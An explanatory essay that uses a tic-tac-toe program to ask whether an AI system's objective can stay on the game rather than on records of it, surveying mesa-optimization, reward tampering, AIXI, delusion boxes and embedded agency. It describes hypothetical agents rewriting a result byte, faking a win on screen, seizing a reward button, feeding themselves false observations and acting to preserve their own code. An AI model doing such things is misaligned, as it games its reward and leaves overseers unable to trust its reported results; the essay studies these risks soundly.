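# Game states and the machines that record them: can an AI system's objective be confined to its task?

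## What a game state is made of, and why that raises a question about objectives

A game state is the situation in a game at a given moment, as the rules define it. In tic-tac-toe it consists of the marks in the nine squares and whose turn it is. Under the rules, X has won if Xs fill one of the eight lines (three rows, three columns, two diagonals). The definition includes no paper, lamps or silicon, but every actual game needs something physical to hold the position. Bertie the Brain, a four-metre-tall machine that Josef Kates built for the 1950 Canadian National Exhibition, showed the board as a grid of lights. Two years later, at Cambridge, A. S. Douglas displayed it on one of the small cathode-ray tubes that normally showed the memory of the EDSAC computer.

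AI developers often want to confine a system's objective to a task, so that the system tries to win a game without interfering with the computer that runs it. But the computer contains only physical representations of the game state. This raises the question of whether a system can have an objective about the game that is distinct from an objective about the machinery, and how anyone could tell.

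Suppose a small program learns to play X in tic-tac-toe. It stores each of the nine squares in two bits of memory (00 for empty, 01 for X, 10 for O), so the board takes up eighteen bits. After every move, a short piece of code checks the eight possible winning lines and writes a result byte: 0 if the game is unfinished, 1 if X has won, 2 if O has won, and 3 for a draw. Other code uses that result to send the training code a reward of 1 for an X win and 0 for anything else, add a line to a log file, and draw a stroke through the three winning marks on the screen.

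The bits, the reward number, the log line and the pixels can each show that X has won. Each is a *record*, a physical state that stands for the game state. The *encoding* is the rule for reading a record, such as "01 means X". The *substrate* is all the hardware and software that stores the records and computes the next state and the score.

Now suppose the developer wants the program to "make X win". At least five objectives fit those words:

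- the position has three Xs in a line;
- the result byte in memory holds a 1;
- the reward number is 1;
- the log file has a line that gives X the win;
- the screen shows a stroke through three Xs.

The objective about the position is *task-scoped* because its value depends only on the game state. The rest are *record-directed* because their value depends on what a record contains, whether or not the record matches the game state.

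In ordinary play, the position determines the result byte, and the result byte determines everything else, so if the code is correct and nothing interferes, all five conditions hold or fail together. A player that chooses moves to satisfy one condition will choose the same moves as a player trying to satisfy another. Watching such games, however many, won't show which condition a player is trying to satisfy.

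Distinguishing these objectives requires a *separating case*, a situation in which the game state and a record of it disagree. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical agent playing Atari video games that rarely sees its real reward and learns mostly from the score on the screen. The agent might be able to change the displayed score while the real score stays the same. The tic-tac-toe version is a program that can write to the screen as well as choose a square. If O completes a column and the program draws a stroke through three Xs, the result is a success under the objective about the screen and a loss under the other four. If instead a stray write changes the result byte before the other code reads it, the reward, the log and the screen all follow the byte, and only the objective about the position remains unmet.

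### Reward, trained network and learned objective

The developer does not settle the player's objective by choosing the reward, because the reward is used only during training. The player is a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers (weights) that turn a board into a choice of move. It starts with random weights and plays badly. As it plays more games, the training code uses the rewards to adjust the weights so that moves that tend to lead to wins become more likely. Eventually the developer stops training and freezes the weights. After that, the developer can delete the code that computes the reward, and the network will still make the same moves.

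The reward is a number used to adjust the network's weights during training. The *learned objective* is whatever the trained network itself pursues, if it pursues anything.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, give the standard account of how reward and learned objective can differ. They call the training algorithm the base optimizer and its criterion the base objective. Sometimes the network that comes out of training may itself search through possible plans for those that score high on some internal criterion. They call such a network a mesa-optimizer, and its criterion the mesa-objective. Programmers write the base objective, but nobody writes the mesa-objective. It is simply whichever internal criterion happened to produce good performance during training. In symbols:

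θ* = argmax_θ E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax_π E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

Here θ stands for the weights and π for a policy, a rule that picks a move in each position. The right-hand part assumes, for simplicity, that the network finds the best policy for its own objective. The left-hand part describes training, which scores only the policy. The internal objective O_mesa affects that score only through the moves it leads to, so two internal objectives that lead to the same moves get the same score.

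Their toy illustration has a button and a lamp. In training, pressing the button always turns on the lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. The developer rewards lamp light. A system whose objective is light and a system whose objective is button presses will both press the button as often as they can, so selection by behaviour can't distinguish between them. The same is true of objectives based on the tic-tac-toe position and on its result byte, as long as the two never disagree in a training game.

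Tic-tac-toe is a slightly awkward example for this argument, as Hubinger and colleagues make clear, because simple rules solve the game perfectly and training need not produce a network that searches. In their sense, a network that has only learned good replies is no more pursuing a win than a bottle cap is pursuing the goal of keeping water in the bottle. They allow that any system has a "behavioral objective", the objective an ideal observer would infer from its behavior, but for a bottle cap that may be no more than "behave like a bottle cap". Tic-tac-toe is still useful because its candidate objectives are short enough to write down. Good play in chess and Go seems to require search, so a learned objective is a much more serious possibility in those games.

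Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, makes the stronger claim that rewards in reinforcement learning (training by reward) guide the training process and are not sources of value for the agents it produces. Part of his evidence comes from DeepMind's work training agents on many Atari games. The games' scores had no common scale, and researchers had to keep adjusting them to get a useful training signal, which is not how anyone would treat a measure of what an agent values. This is decent evidence about how developers use reward numbers, but it doesn't settle what a network ends up pursuing after training on them. If Hubinger and colleagues are right that training scores only the policy, then "the reward number is 1" remains a candidate objective, along with those about the position and the screen.

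### The score has to be somewhere

In the mathematics of reinforcement learning, the reward comes from the environment. Amodei and colleagues take that idea literally under the heading "Environmental Embedding". Even a reward as abstract as the score in a board game has to be computed by something physical, such as a sensor or a set of transistors. An agent with a broad enough range of actions could interfere with that object and give itself a high score "by fiat". This is a form of *tampering*, which means changing the process that produces the reward, or the information that goes into it, instead of doing the task. Amodei and colleagues conclude that nobody can build a perfectly faithful implementation of an abstract objective function, because some sequences of actions physically replace the function.

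The conclusion is only that no circuit or code can keep computing "three in a line" correctly whatever the agent does. "Three in a line" is still a valid function of the position. The argument also applies only if the agent has one of those destructive sequences available, which Amodei and colleagues acknowledge by restricting the point to "sufficiently broadly acting agents". If a player can only output a number from one to nine, and the program checks that number before using it, there may be no such sequence.

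Still, outputs that look narrow can affect more than their designers expect. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers who breed programs by repeated variation and selection, includes an example titled *Tic-tac-toe Memory Bomb*. In 1997, students in Risto Miikkulainen's graduate AI class at the University of Texas at Austin held a five-in-a-row tournament on an infinitely large board. One system evolved its players, and its encoding of moves happened to let them request squares enormously far away. Players that opened with such a move won often, because the opposing programs enlarged their stored boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match.

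The evolved players won these games because the opponents' programs had limited memory and crashed, not because of five marks in a row. The crashes depended on the substrate, but the players caused them with ordinary moves. There is no sign that the players represented memory or crashes, and selection favoured the distant move simply because it won. The wins were arguably genuine, since the tournament treated a crash as a forfeit, but then "X has won" meant something different in the tournament from what it means in the rules of the board game, and the players had adapted to the tournament. Amodei and colleagues mention a broadly similar surprise, in which a search for a circuit that would keep time produced a radio that picked up regular emissions from a nearby PC.

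### Services that stop at the task

This matters for Drexler's well-known argument that advanced AI can take the form of many separate services, each with a task of bounded scope and duration, instead of a single general agent with goals for the world at large. His favourite example is machine translation. A translation system may need to know a great deal about history, psychology and engineering, but its only goal is to translate the sentence it has received, and making it more intelligent does not widen that goal. Shah (2019), in a summary also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, defines a service as something that "delivers bounded results for some task using bounded resources in bounded time". In a comment on Shah's summary, Peter McCluskey explains the idea in terms of which parts of spacetime a system cares about, and writes that a bounded one "only cares about specific outputs of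 a specific process".

The proposal assumes that objectives stop at the task, but a narrow subject does not guarantee this. Drexler recalls the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarking, in about 1990, that a system with the goal of playing the best possible chess could serve that goal by converting every resource within reach into chess-playing machinery. The goal is still task-scoped, because it concerns only chess and the hardware is a means to it. Drexler's answer is to bound the objective in time and space as well, and to penalize resource use and effects outside the task, so that the penalty for seizing hardware exceeds the benefit.

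It is unclear whether a real system would ever arrive at Minsky's plan. ESRogs, a commenter on Shah's summary, thought that AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, could become vastly better than any human at Go without trying to get more computing power. If extra training did lead to something strange, ESRogs expected moves that crash the program long before anything like a break-out. The Texas tournament fits that guess fairly well.

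However, an objective can be limited in time and resources and still be record-directed. An example is "make the screen show a win for X before this game ends, using at most one second of computing time". Its results, resources and time are all bounded, so it meets Shah's definition. McCluskey's phrase arguably fits this objective better than the one about the position, because the outputs of a process are physical things like bytes and pixels. The problem is hard to see in translation because the customer wants the output text itself, whereas a message that X has won is worth having only if X has won.

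*Drexler on AI Risk*, a sympathetic review by McCluskey, raises a related doubt. McCluskey is confident that a fairly rigorous line exists between narrow and broad goals, but is dissatisfied with the available descriptions of it. Some cases are easy to classify. Software that waits for a command, produces a result and returns to its previous state has a narrow goal, and a general-purpose agent built to maximise a company's share price has a broad one. But useful software often needs memory, which McCluskey finds complicates the classification. Even a tic-tac-toe program has memory if it keeps its log from one game to the next.

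Shah found it reasonable to expect that such systems would specialise in bounded tasks and would not search broadly for long-term plans, but he said he would still worry about "inner optimizers", meaning learned objectives. Hubinger and colleagues partly support Drexler, suggesting that training on highly restricted tasks, for example through his services, may make a network less likely to become an optimizer. But if a network does learn an unwanted objective, the narrowness of its training task does not determine whether that objective concerns the game position or the byte that records it.

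### Two questions that are easy to confuse

Anyone who wants to confine a system to tic-tac-toe has to ask whether the game and its records are well distinguished on the machine being used. They are in the case of the doctored screen, because the board bits still hold the real position and anyone can compare the screen with them. But a hardware fault could flip two of the board bits, turning an O into an X that completes a row. If the game exists only in those eighteen bits, it is unclear whether a record has gone wrong or the position has changed. We can't settle this by studying the network, because the answer depends on what someone decides to count as the game.

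Whether a particular trained system respects the distinction is a separate, empirical question, and the evidence is in its training, behaviour and weights. A developer may define the game perfectly and still train a network whose objective is what the screen shows. Or the network may never have done anything suspicious, but in a set-up described so loosely that nobody could say what would count as suspicious. Amodei and colleagues encounter both difficulties when they suggest making agents optimise some variables while remaining indifferent to others. They note that even if the method worked, one would have to make sure that the chosen variables are the ones people care about, and not aliased or partially observed versions of them.

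## Deciding when a machine's state counts as a given position

Before we can ask whether a system pursues the position or a record of it, we have to specify which physical states of the machine count as which positions. The tic-tac-toe program's encoding does this with two bits per square (01 for X, for example). Written as a function, an encoding E takes a physical state p and returns a game state E(p). Many physical states share a game state, because the chip's temperature and the exact voltage in each memory cell make no difference to the board. Other physical states have no corresponding game state.

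More of the machine's states correspond to no position than one might expect. The encoding uses only three of the four values that two bits can take. The rules of play exclude more states, because X moves first, so there are always either equally many Xs and Os or one extra X, and play stops when someone wins.

| Condition on the eighteen bits | Patterns left |
|---|---|
| None | 2^18 = 262,144 |
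| No square holds the unused value 11 | 3^9 = 19,683 |
| The numbers of Xs and Os also fit alternating turns | 6,046 |
| Nobody has moved after a win | 5,478 |

Only about 2% of the patterns are positions that can arise in play. An objective that depends only on the position gives no value to the other 98%.

The result byte has no such gaps. If the line-checking code tests X's lines first and never validates the rest of the board, it will report a win for X on 28,000 of the patterns, only 626 of which are positions in which X has won. A system that could write freely to the board's memory would therefore have far more ways to satisfy an objective about the byte than one about the position.

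### Matching the machine's steps to the moves

A machine's states count as positions only if, besides having assigned meanings, they change as the game's positions do. Horsman, Stepney and colleagues (2013), in *When does a physical system compute?*, draw this condition as a square. The bottom edge shows the machine's electronics settling from one physical state into another after someone enters a move. The top edge shows the rules turning the old position and the move into a new position. The two upright edges are the encoding, which assigns a position to each physical state.

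This gives two routes from the bottom left corner to the top right. One can let the machine run and then read the result, or read the position first and then apply the rules. The square "commutes" if both routes end at the same position:

E(H(p, m)) = T(E(p), m)

Here H(p, m) is the machine's physical state after move m, and T(s, m) is the position that the rules give after move m in position s. When nobody enters a move, the position should stay the same.

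The condition has to hold for every legal move in every position, including those that never come up. Tic-tac-toe has 16,167 pairs of a reachable position and a legal move, and a full-length game includes nine of them.

Horsman and colleagues ask only that the two results be "close enough", since no physical process fits a model exactly. Digital machines allow for the difference by treating a range of voltages as the same value. In the modern chips that Curtis-Trudel (2024) describes in *Computation in Context*, a voltage near 0 counts as low, a voltage near 2 or 3 volts counts as high, and anything else counts as neither. Once the voltages have been read as low or high, the position they represent must match exactly, because a board with one wrong square is a different position.

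Designers choose an encoding, and the hardware may fit more than one. Curtis-Trudel describes a circuit that outputs 5 volts only when both inputs are at 5 volts. If 5 volts means 1, the circuit computes AND, and if 5 volts means 0, it computes OR. Similarly, if we read 01 as O and 10 as X in the tic-tac-toe program, the machine still plays by the rules, but O now moves first. The square commutes under both readings, but a win for X under one is a win for O under the other. The objective "Make X win" is therefore incomplete until somebody specifies the reading.

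### Rocks, walls and labels chosen afterwards

Some philosophers have argued that this freedom makes claims about computation empty. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton, a machine with a fixed list of states and rules for moving between them. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) explains his argument with the example of a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. Radiation and gravity from the rock's surroundings keep changing its exact physical state, which never repeats, so each minute has its own set of states. To count the rock as alternating between A and B, Putnam labels the sets for the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes A and the rest B.

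The same trick gives a rock a game of tic-tac-toe. We can list the ten positions of a nine-move game that X wins and assign them in order to ten successive minutes. Under that labelling, the rock goes through the whole game and ends with a win for X. Searle's *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990) similarly claims that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern of molecular movement in it had the same structure as the program. If labels like these are acceptable, "X has won" is true of almost any object, and an objective about the position excludes nothing.

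Chalmers replies that Putnam's rock reproduces only one run of the automaton. A real implementation must satisfy conditionals of the form "if the system were in this state, it would pass into that one", even for states that never occur. The rock fails this test because even the transitions it made were accidental, since it might have done something else in slightly different surroundings, and because nothing in it corresponds to the moves that nobody played. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) gives the example of a system that yields 9 from 3 × 3 on one run, which does not multiply unless it would also give the right product for other inputs.

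Chalmers himself shows that this reply needs strengthening. Suppose the rock contains a clock (a part that reliably steps through a sequence of states) and a dial (a part that stays wherever someone sets it). The unused dial settings supply physical states for all the runs that did not happen. With suitable labels, the rock then meets the stricter condition for any automaton that takes no input.

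Tic-tac-toe takes input, so a simple clock cannot implement it. But a system with the right outward behaviour, a dial and a memory of all its inputs still counts as implementing every automaton with that behaviour. The list of inputs determines which state the automaton should be in, so each list can be labelled with that state. This is less strange than it sounds for a game, because a list of moves is a good record. However, anyone reading the list has to replay the game to find out who won, so the encoding includes computation that one might have expected the machine to do.

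Chalmers's remedy is to split each state into components and give each component its own physical region. In tic-tac-toe these would be the nine squares, each with its own two bits, and each square must be able to change independently of the others. Fake implementations can meet even this requirement, but only by growing at every step. One with three components would be about 5 × 10^47 times larger after a hundred steps. Chalmers does not rule out such implementations as a logical possibility. He also worries that requiring separate regions may be too strict, because a computer with virtual memory moves its data around. An encoding for such a computer would have to track the board's current address.

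In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) answers Chalmers with a weaker claim than Putnam's: over a finite period, every open system implements the trace of an automaton's run, meaning the sequence of states the automaton actually goes through. This may still matter for theories that explain minds by the programs they run, but it is much less of a problem for objectives about games. A player choosing a move has to compare the positions that different moves would lead to, most of which will never occur. A rock whose states are labelled as the positions of one finished game gives no basis for that comparison.

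Searle's objection is harder to dismiss. He thought a tighter definition of computation could probably stop the wall from counting as running WordStar, but he held that an observer would still be assigning the 0s and 1s to the physics. The example of the swapped Xs and Os suggests he is right, and Chalmers concedes that observers can choose among several correct descriptions of a system.

A machine's state can be described under different encodings, but that doesn't make every description correct. Curtis-Trudel borrows an example from the logician Gottlob Frege, in which a pile of playing cards is fifty-two if one counts cards and one if one counts packs. Counting is still not trivial, because "how many cards?" has only one answer. Similarly, once a designer has fixed the encoding, whether the machine satisfies it is an empirical question.

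The designer has to fix the encoding in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* describes Jack Copeland's objection that Putnam constructs his labels after the computation is given. A developer who could revise the encoding after each game could count almost any outcome as a win for X.

### From conditionals to interventions

Causal abstraction is a modern version of Chalmers's condition that replaces "what would happen if" with something closer to an experiment. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, start with two causal models. Each is a set of variables with a rule for computing every variable from others. The low-level model L might describe the bits in the machine, and the high-level model H the squares and the result of the game. An intervention overrides the rule for a variable,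 for example by holding it at a chosen value. H is an abstraction of L if

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every low-level intervention i that has a high-level counterpart. The map τ translates states, as an encoding does, and ω translates interventions. This is another square with two routes. Intervening on the machine and then reading the outcome must give the same result as making the corresponding change in the abstract game.

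Suppose a technician holds the bits of the centre square at 01 and runs the line-checking code. The matching high-level intervention puts an X in the centre. If the X completes a line, both models should give a win for X. The high-level model has to include all 19,683 well-formed boards, because adding a mark by hand often breaks the alternation of turns. Holding a square at 11 has no high-level counterpart, so the definition requires nothing in that case.

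An encoding that reads the position from the screen instead of the bits fails the test. It works just as well in ordinary play, because the screen always matches the bits. But if the technician draws an X in the centre of the screen, the result byte stays the same, since the code never reads the screen. Interventions can therefore distinguish the record that determines how the game proceeds from records that only copy it.

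The test still depends on which translations are allowed. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, any neural network can be mapped to any algorithm if translations are unrestricted. Geiger and colleagues accept this but add that a mapping that doesn't reflect how a system works is unlikely to help predict its behaviour in new situations. That is another reason to prefer an encoding that is simple and chosen beforehand.

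### Which record is official

Suppose the board bits pass all these tests, and then one of them flips by accident. X has the top left and top middle squares, O has the centre and the bottom right, and it is X's turn. The fault changes the top right square from 00 to 01. The board now has three Xs in its top row, and the code reports a win. These are exactly the bits that X would have produced by playing there. (A fault that turns an O into an X is easier to catch, because it always leaves at least two more Xs than Os.)

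The Stanford Encyclopedia compares two accounts of a computer that should compute a function f but malfunctions and gives a different output. On a causal account, the computer has simply computed some other function g. On a mechanistic account, which refers to the functions of the machine's components, it has miscomputed. Geiger and colleagues face a similar choice with a network that almost fits an algorithm. A more complicated algorithm would fit the network perfectly, including its errors. We can call them errors only if we give priority to the simpler algorithm, even though it fits less well.

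A mismatch also does not show where the fault lies. Horsman and colleagues mention the OPERA experiment, which announced faster-than-light neutrinos in 2011. A cable connected in an unexpected way had led to a wrong time stamp, which produced the apparent conflict with relativity. Someone who finds that a game log doesn't match the board has the same problem, and also has to know which of the two is supposed to be right.

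One possible convention treats the current board bits as the official position. X has then won, however the third X got there. This convention is simple, but it removes any difference between the position and the board in memory. A player that can write to those bits can win by changing them, and that win satisfies an objective about the position as well as any other win does.

Another convention makes the history of moves official, so the position is whatever results from applying the rules to the accepted moves, starting with an empty board. In the example there have been four moves, so the game is unfinished and the flipped bit is a mistake in a copy. Chess needs some history anyway, because the right to castle depends on whether the king and rook have moved, which a diagram of the pieces doesn't show.

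But the history is also stored in some physical record. If a player says "centre" and a clerk types "corner", the designer must already have decided whether the announced move or the typed one is official. *The View from Within* (Gonda, Fankhauser and De les Coves, 2026) models observers as physical systems and makes the general point that a record alone does not determine what an observer knows about an object, because the inference also depends on the interaction that produced the record and the possible starting states. A log line that gives X the top right square is good evidence of a move if the logging code reads the keyboard, but if the code copies the board bits, the line only repeats any fault in them.

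A tournament could also leave disputes to an arbiter, who compares the log, the screen and the players' accounts. The designer still has to say whether a ruling is evidence about which moves the players made, in which case the arbiter can be wrong, or whether it makes the result official. If it makes the result official, the arbiter cannot be wrong about the winner, but persuading the arbiter becomes a way to win. Final rulings are useful in a tournament with human players, but for someone trying to confine an AI system, they add the arbiter to the things the system might have reason to influence.

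### What the designer has to write down

The question "which position is the machine in?" has a definite answer only relative to an encoding, an operating range and a rule for disputes. For the tic-tac-toe program, a designer might specify them like this:

- **Encoding:** each square has its own two bits, read at their current address, and only the 5,478 patterns reachable in play count as positions.
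- **Operating range:** the chip stays within its rated voltage and temperature, and moves arrive only as digits from one to nine.
- **Disputes:** the sequence of accepted keypresses is official, and if the board disagrees with it, the program stops and rebuilds the board from that sequence.

Other people can then test the specification by running all 16,167 combinations of position and move, holding individual squares at chosen values to see whether the result changes with them, and flipping bits to see whether the rule for disputes gives a single verdict. Chess has far too many positions to try them all, so the designer would have to rely on a sample and on reasoning about the code.

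The operating range matters because legal moves can take a machine outside it. In the Texas five-in-a-row tournament, the position after a very distant move was still clear under the rules, but the programs that had crashed no longer had a record of it.

The rule for disputes is easy to leave out because the records agree in normal play. But without it, a developer who discovers that the player has been writing to the board bits has no basis for saying whether the player won the game or corrupted the record.

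## Choosing where the formal model puts the task and the reward

Once a designer has decided which record is official, it is clear what counts as a win. To ask whether a player might get its reward some other way, we also need a model of what the player can do and what would follow. Researchers in reinforcement learning usually use a *Markov decision process* (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule

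p(s′, r | s, a)

for the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′ and reward r. The agent chooses the actions and tries to collect as much total reward as it can. "Markov" refers to a condition on the states: each must contain everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. Under the rules of tic-tac-toe the board is enough, because the order in which the marks arrived has no effect on who can still win.

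The chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in Sutton and Barto's standard textbook on reinforcement learning assigns anything that the agent cannot change arbitrarily to the environment. A robot's motors and sensors therefore usually count as environment, although they are inside its body. The computation of the reward also belongs to the environment, because it defines the task and so must be beyond the agent's "ability to change arbitrarily". The boundary between agent and environment marks the limit of the agent's control, not its knowledge, so the agent may know exactly how the reward is computed.

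The tic-tac-toe program fits this convention as long as the player can only name a square. If a bug lets the player write any value to the result byte, the byte becomes part of the agent under the general rule. But the byte also determines the reward, which has to be outside the agent. The convention is therefore a requirement that the machine can fail to meet even when the diagram is drawn correctly.

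### One move from the end, modelled three ways

Suppose X has the top left, top right, middle left and bottom middle squares, and O has the top middle, centre, middle right and bottom left. X has to play in the bottom right, the only empty square. This completes no line, so the game is a draw and the line-checking code writes a 3 in the result byte. Because of the bug, the player can then change the 3 to a 1 before the reward code reads it.

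In the simplest model, the state is the board. There are two states (the board with one square empty and the full board), one action, and a reward of 0. The write does not appear. A developer could add an action called "play and write" that leads to the same full board with a reward of 1. The model would then predict the reward correctly, but it would describe a game with an odd scoring rule. Because the model has no variable for the byte, it can't represent the byte being wrong, and any player would pass a check for whether it had altered the byte.

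A better model uses the board and the byte together as the state:

| | Play | Play and write |
|---|---|---|
| Next state | full board, byte 3 | full board, byte 1 |
| Value if the objective is about the position | 0 | 0 |
| Value if the objective is about the byte | 0 | 1 |

A full board with the result byte set to 1 distinguishes the board-only model from one that also includes the byte. The 5,478 reachable positions and four result values make 21,912 combinations, and the byte is wrong in 16,434 of them. The board-only model cannot represent any of those 16,434.

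We could also take the state to be the whole machine, including the line-checking code, the reward code and the player's own weights. This model can describe a player that rewrites the line checker, uses up the memory (as in the Texas tournament) or changes its own weights. But it has no list of actions, because the player's move is just part of the machine's passage from one state to the next. Someone has to specify which bits are the player and what would count as a different choice. The model is also far too big to write down, since a single megabyte of memory has 2^8,388,608 possible states, a number with over two and a half million digits.

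### AIXI and its fixed channels

AIXI is a theoretical ideal of a fully general agent. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) models such an agent and its environment as two computing machines that share two tapes. The agent writes actions on one tape for the environment to read, and the environment writes observations and rewards on the other. Each machine also has a work tape that the other machine cannot reach.

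AIXI doesn't know which program the environment is running, so it considers all of them. At step k it chooses

a_k = argmax_{a_k} Σ_{o_k r_k} … max_{a_m} Σ_{o_m r_m} [r_k + … + r_m] Σ_{q : U(q, a_1…a_m) = o_1r_1…o_mr_m} 2^(−ℓ(q))

The last sum covers every program q that, when run on a universal computer U, turns the actions a into the observations o and rewards r. Each extra bit in a program's length ℓ(q) halves that program's weight. The rest of the formula averages over what the environment might send and takes the best action at every step up to the last step, m. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) explains that AIXI effectively learns by eliminating programs that conflict with the history so far. No real computer could carry out the full calculation.

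This is a *Cartesian model*, named after Descartes's separation of mind and matter. The agent and the channels that carry its inputs and rewards are outside the world it acts on.

AIXI can still represent a good deal of tampering. Some of its candidate programs simulate the whole tic-tac-toe computer, including the result byte and the bug. If writing to the byte ever brings a reward of 1 on a drawn board, that observation rules out the programs that contain only the rules of the game. AIXI maximises the reward it receives, so it will then use the bug whenever that is the surest way to get a 1. Demski and Garrabrant make the same point in *Embedded Agency* (2019) with the example of a button that AIXI's programmers press when they like what it does. AIXI can get more reward by taking control of the button than by working out what the programmers want.

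AIXI cannot represent a change to itself. Its formula takes the best action at every later step, so it assumes that the same calculation will still be running then, whatever AIXI does now. AIXI can foresee that an action will stop the rewards, but not that it will rewrite the program that chooses the next action. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a video game player who watches the screen and presses buttons, and never supposes that the game is simulating the player.

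AIXI also has trouble modeling opponents like itself. It considers only environments that some program can approximate from below, and no program can approximate AIXI in this way. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that an environment containing a second AIXI is therefore missing from the first one's hypotheses. If two AIXIs played tic-tac-toe, neither would have a correct model of the other. Real players are ordinary programs and avoid this problem, but they may still be unable to hold a full model of the computer they run on.

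### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau ask what agents like AIXI would do if they could control their own inputs. They divide the world into an inner environment and a "delusion box" between it and the agent. The box applies a function d to each observation from the inner environment before passing it to the agent. At first d leaves observations unchanged, but each of the agent's actions includes both an ordinary move and a new program for d, so the agent can give itself any observation it chooses. In our example, the inner environment would be the game, and the box would be code that the player could insert between the game and its own inputs.

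They compare four agents that plan in the same way and differ in what they value:

| Agent | What it values | Uses the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | the reward in each observation | yes |
| Goal-seeking | observations that meet a given condition, the sooner the better | yes |
| Prediction-seeking | correct predictions of its next observation | yes |
| Knowledge-seeking | ruling out as many candidate environments as possible | not consistently |

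Let P be the probability that the reinforcement-learning agent gives to having a delusion box, and r̄ the average reward it expects if it has one and leaves it alone. Using the box is worth more than P, because the box can supply a reward of 1 every time. Leaving it alone is worth less than P·r̄ + (1 − P), even if the agent would get full reward in a world without a box. So the agent will use the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), if not before. For a player that wins half its games, this threshold is two thirds.

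The goal-seeking agent is more relevant to confining a system to a task, because "get three Xs in a line" sounds like an objective about the game. But Ring and Orseau define the agent's goal as a condition on its observations, so it only has to see a winning board. X needs at least three moves to win honestly, but only one step to fake the sight of a win. Since each step of delay halves the value of success, under their formula the agent uses the box once it believes the chance that the box will work is above 2^(1−3), or a quarter.

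The prediction-seeking agent programs the box to produce observations that are easy to predict. The knowledge-seeking agent has no lasting use for the box, because the agent can't learn anything about the inner environment from faked observations.

Ring and Orseau call these results "statements" supported by "arguments", not theorems, and they ran no experiments. For our purposes, the main limitation is that none of the four agents values the state of the game in the inner environment. The knowledge-seeker avoids the box, but its objective doesn't include winning at tic-tac-toe. The comparison shows what can go wrong when an objective depends on inputs, but not how an agent with a task-scoped objective would behave. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, a reply by Bill Hibbard, proposes agents that value states of the environment as their own model describes them.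 This approach requires the model to be accurate.

Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, the only alternative to the agent's own program is a "simpleton" that always does the same thing and receives no reward. A reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box can give itself full reward for as long as its program survives, so the best such agent behaves exactly like one that aims only to preserve its code. A game-playing agent like this would care about the game only where it affected that code's survival.

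### Putting the agent inside the world

Even in that version, the code is stored in the environment but an infinitely fast device outside runs it. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, removed the outside device too. Their agent is an *embedded agent*, one that is part of the world it acts on. It is a set of bits in the environment, and the environment computes what those bits do next. The value of a history of such bits, π, is

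V(π_{<t}) = Σ_{π_t} ρ(π_t | π_{<t}) [γ_t u(π_{1:t}) + V(π_{1:t})]

Here ρ is a probability model of the world, u scores the history up to time t, and γ_t is the weight given to that time. The equation no longer contains actions or observations. The programmers choose the initial bits, up to some maximum length, and then the world runs.

This is the general form of the whole-machine model of tic-tac-toe, and it has the same difficulty. Orseau and Ring write that the boundary between agent and environment "may quickly blur or disappear" once the two interact. They add that the agent need not contain any representation of u, much as a trained network need not contain the reward used to select it. They concede that for narrow AI their framework may look like a step backward, since it makes an agent's actions harder to reason about. Wyeth and Hutter are more critical, and are not convinced that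 the most extreme version is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little.

Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, offer a compromise that is probably more useful to a developer. They keep the usual states and actions but add the agent's policy as a variable that can change at each step:

π_{t+1} = f(π_t, s_t, a_t)

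They then distinguish two predictions. The first is what will happen if a policy is installed now, allowing for any later changes to it. The second assumes that the policy will stay in force permanently. If a move would scramble the player's weights, only the first prediction includes the damage.

Demski and Garrabrant's account of embedded agency is broader and less formal. Their embedded agent has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than its environment, can reason about and improve itself, and is made of the same sort of parts as everything else. They argue that nobody yet knows how to formalise even a simple choice for such an agent. In one example, an agent that can reason about its own source code can take either $5 or $10. If it is going to take the $5, then "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is true in logic, because a false condition implies anything. Some designs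 find a proof of that sentence and take the $5 because of it.

The tic-tac-toe machine raises a milder version of this problem. If the whole machine is deterministic, only one thing will happen next, so it is unclear what it means to ask what would happen if the player wrote to the byte. A developer can answer by overriding the player's output and letting the machine run on, like the technician who holds a square at a chosen value. An agent reasoning about itself can't override its own output from outside the machine. The open problems that Demski and Garrabrant describe are mostly about how an agent should reason, and they need not prevent someone else from analysing a small machine.

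Wyeth and Hutter studied the most direct way to repair AIXI, which is to treat its actions and inputs as a single sequence and predict both with the same programs. They proved that this version can fail even in a very simple environment, where every action is a 0 or a 1 and the reward equals the action. For some sequences of actions, the reward predictions never converge to the correct value. A standard rescaling of the probabilities solves the problem for deterministic environments. The failure also depends on worst-case actions, which the agent may never choose. Still, they conclude that the technical difficulties justify Hutter's original decision to study Cartesian agents.

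### The boundary as a choice

Many researchers would say there is nothing to repair, because a boundary is a modelling choice. Sutton and Barto write that it can lie in different places for different purposes. In their exercise about driving, the driver's actions could be muscle twitches, pedal and wheel movements, the turning forces on the tyres, or choices of where to go. They ask whether there is any fundamental reason to prefer one, or whether it is "a free choice".

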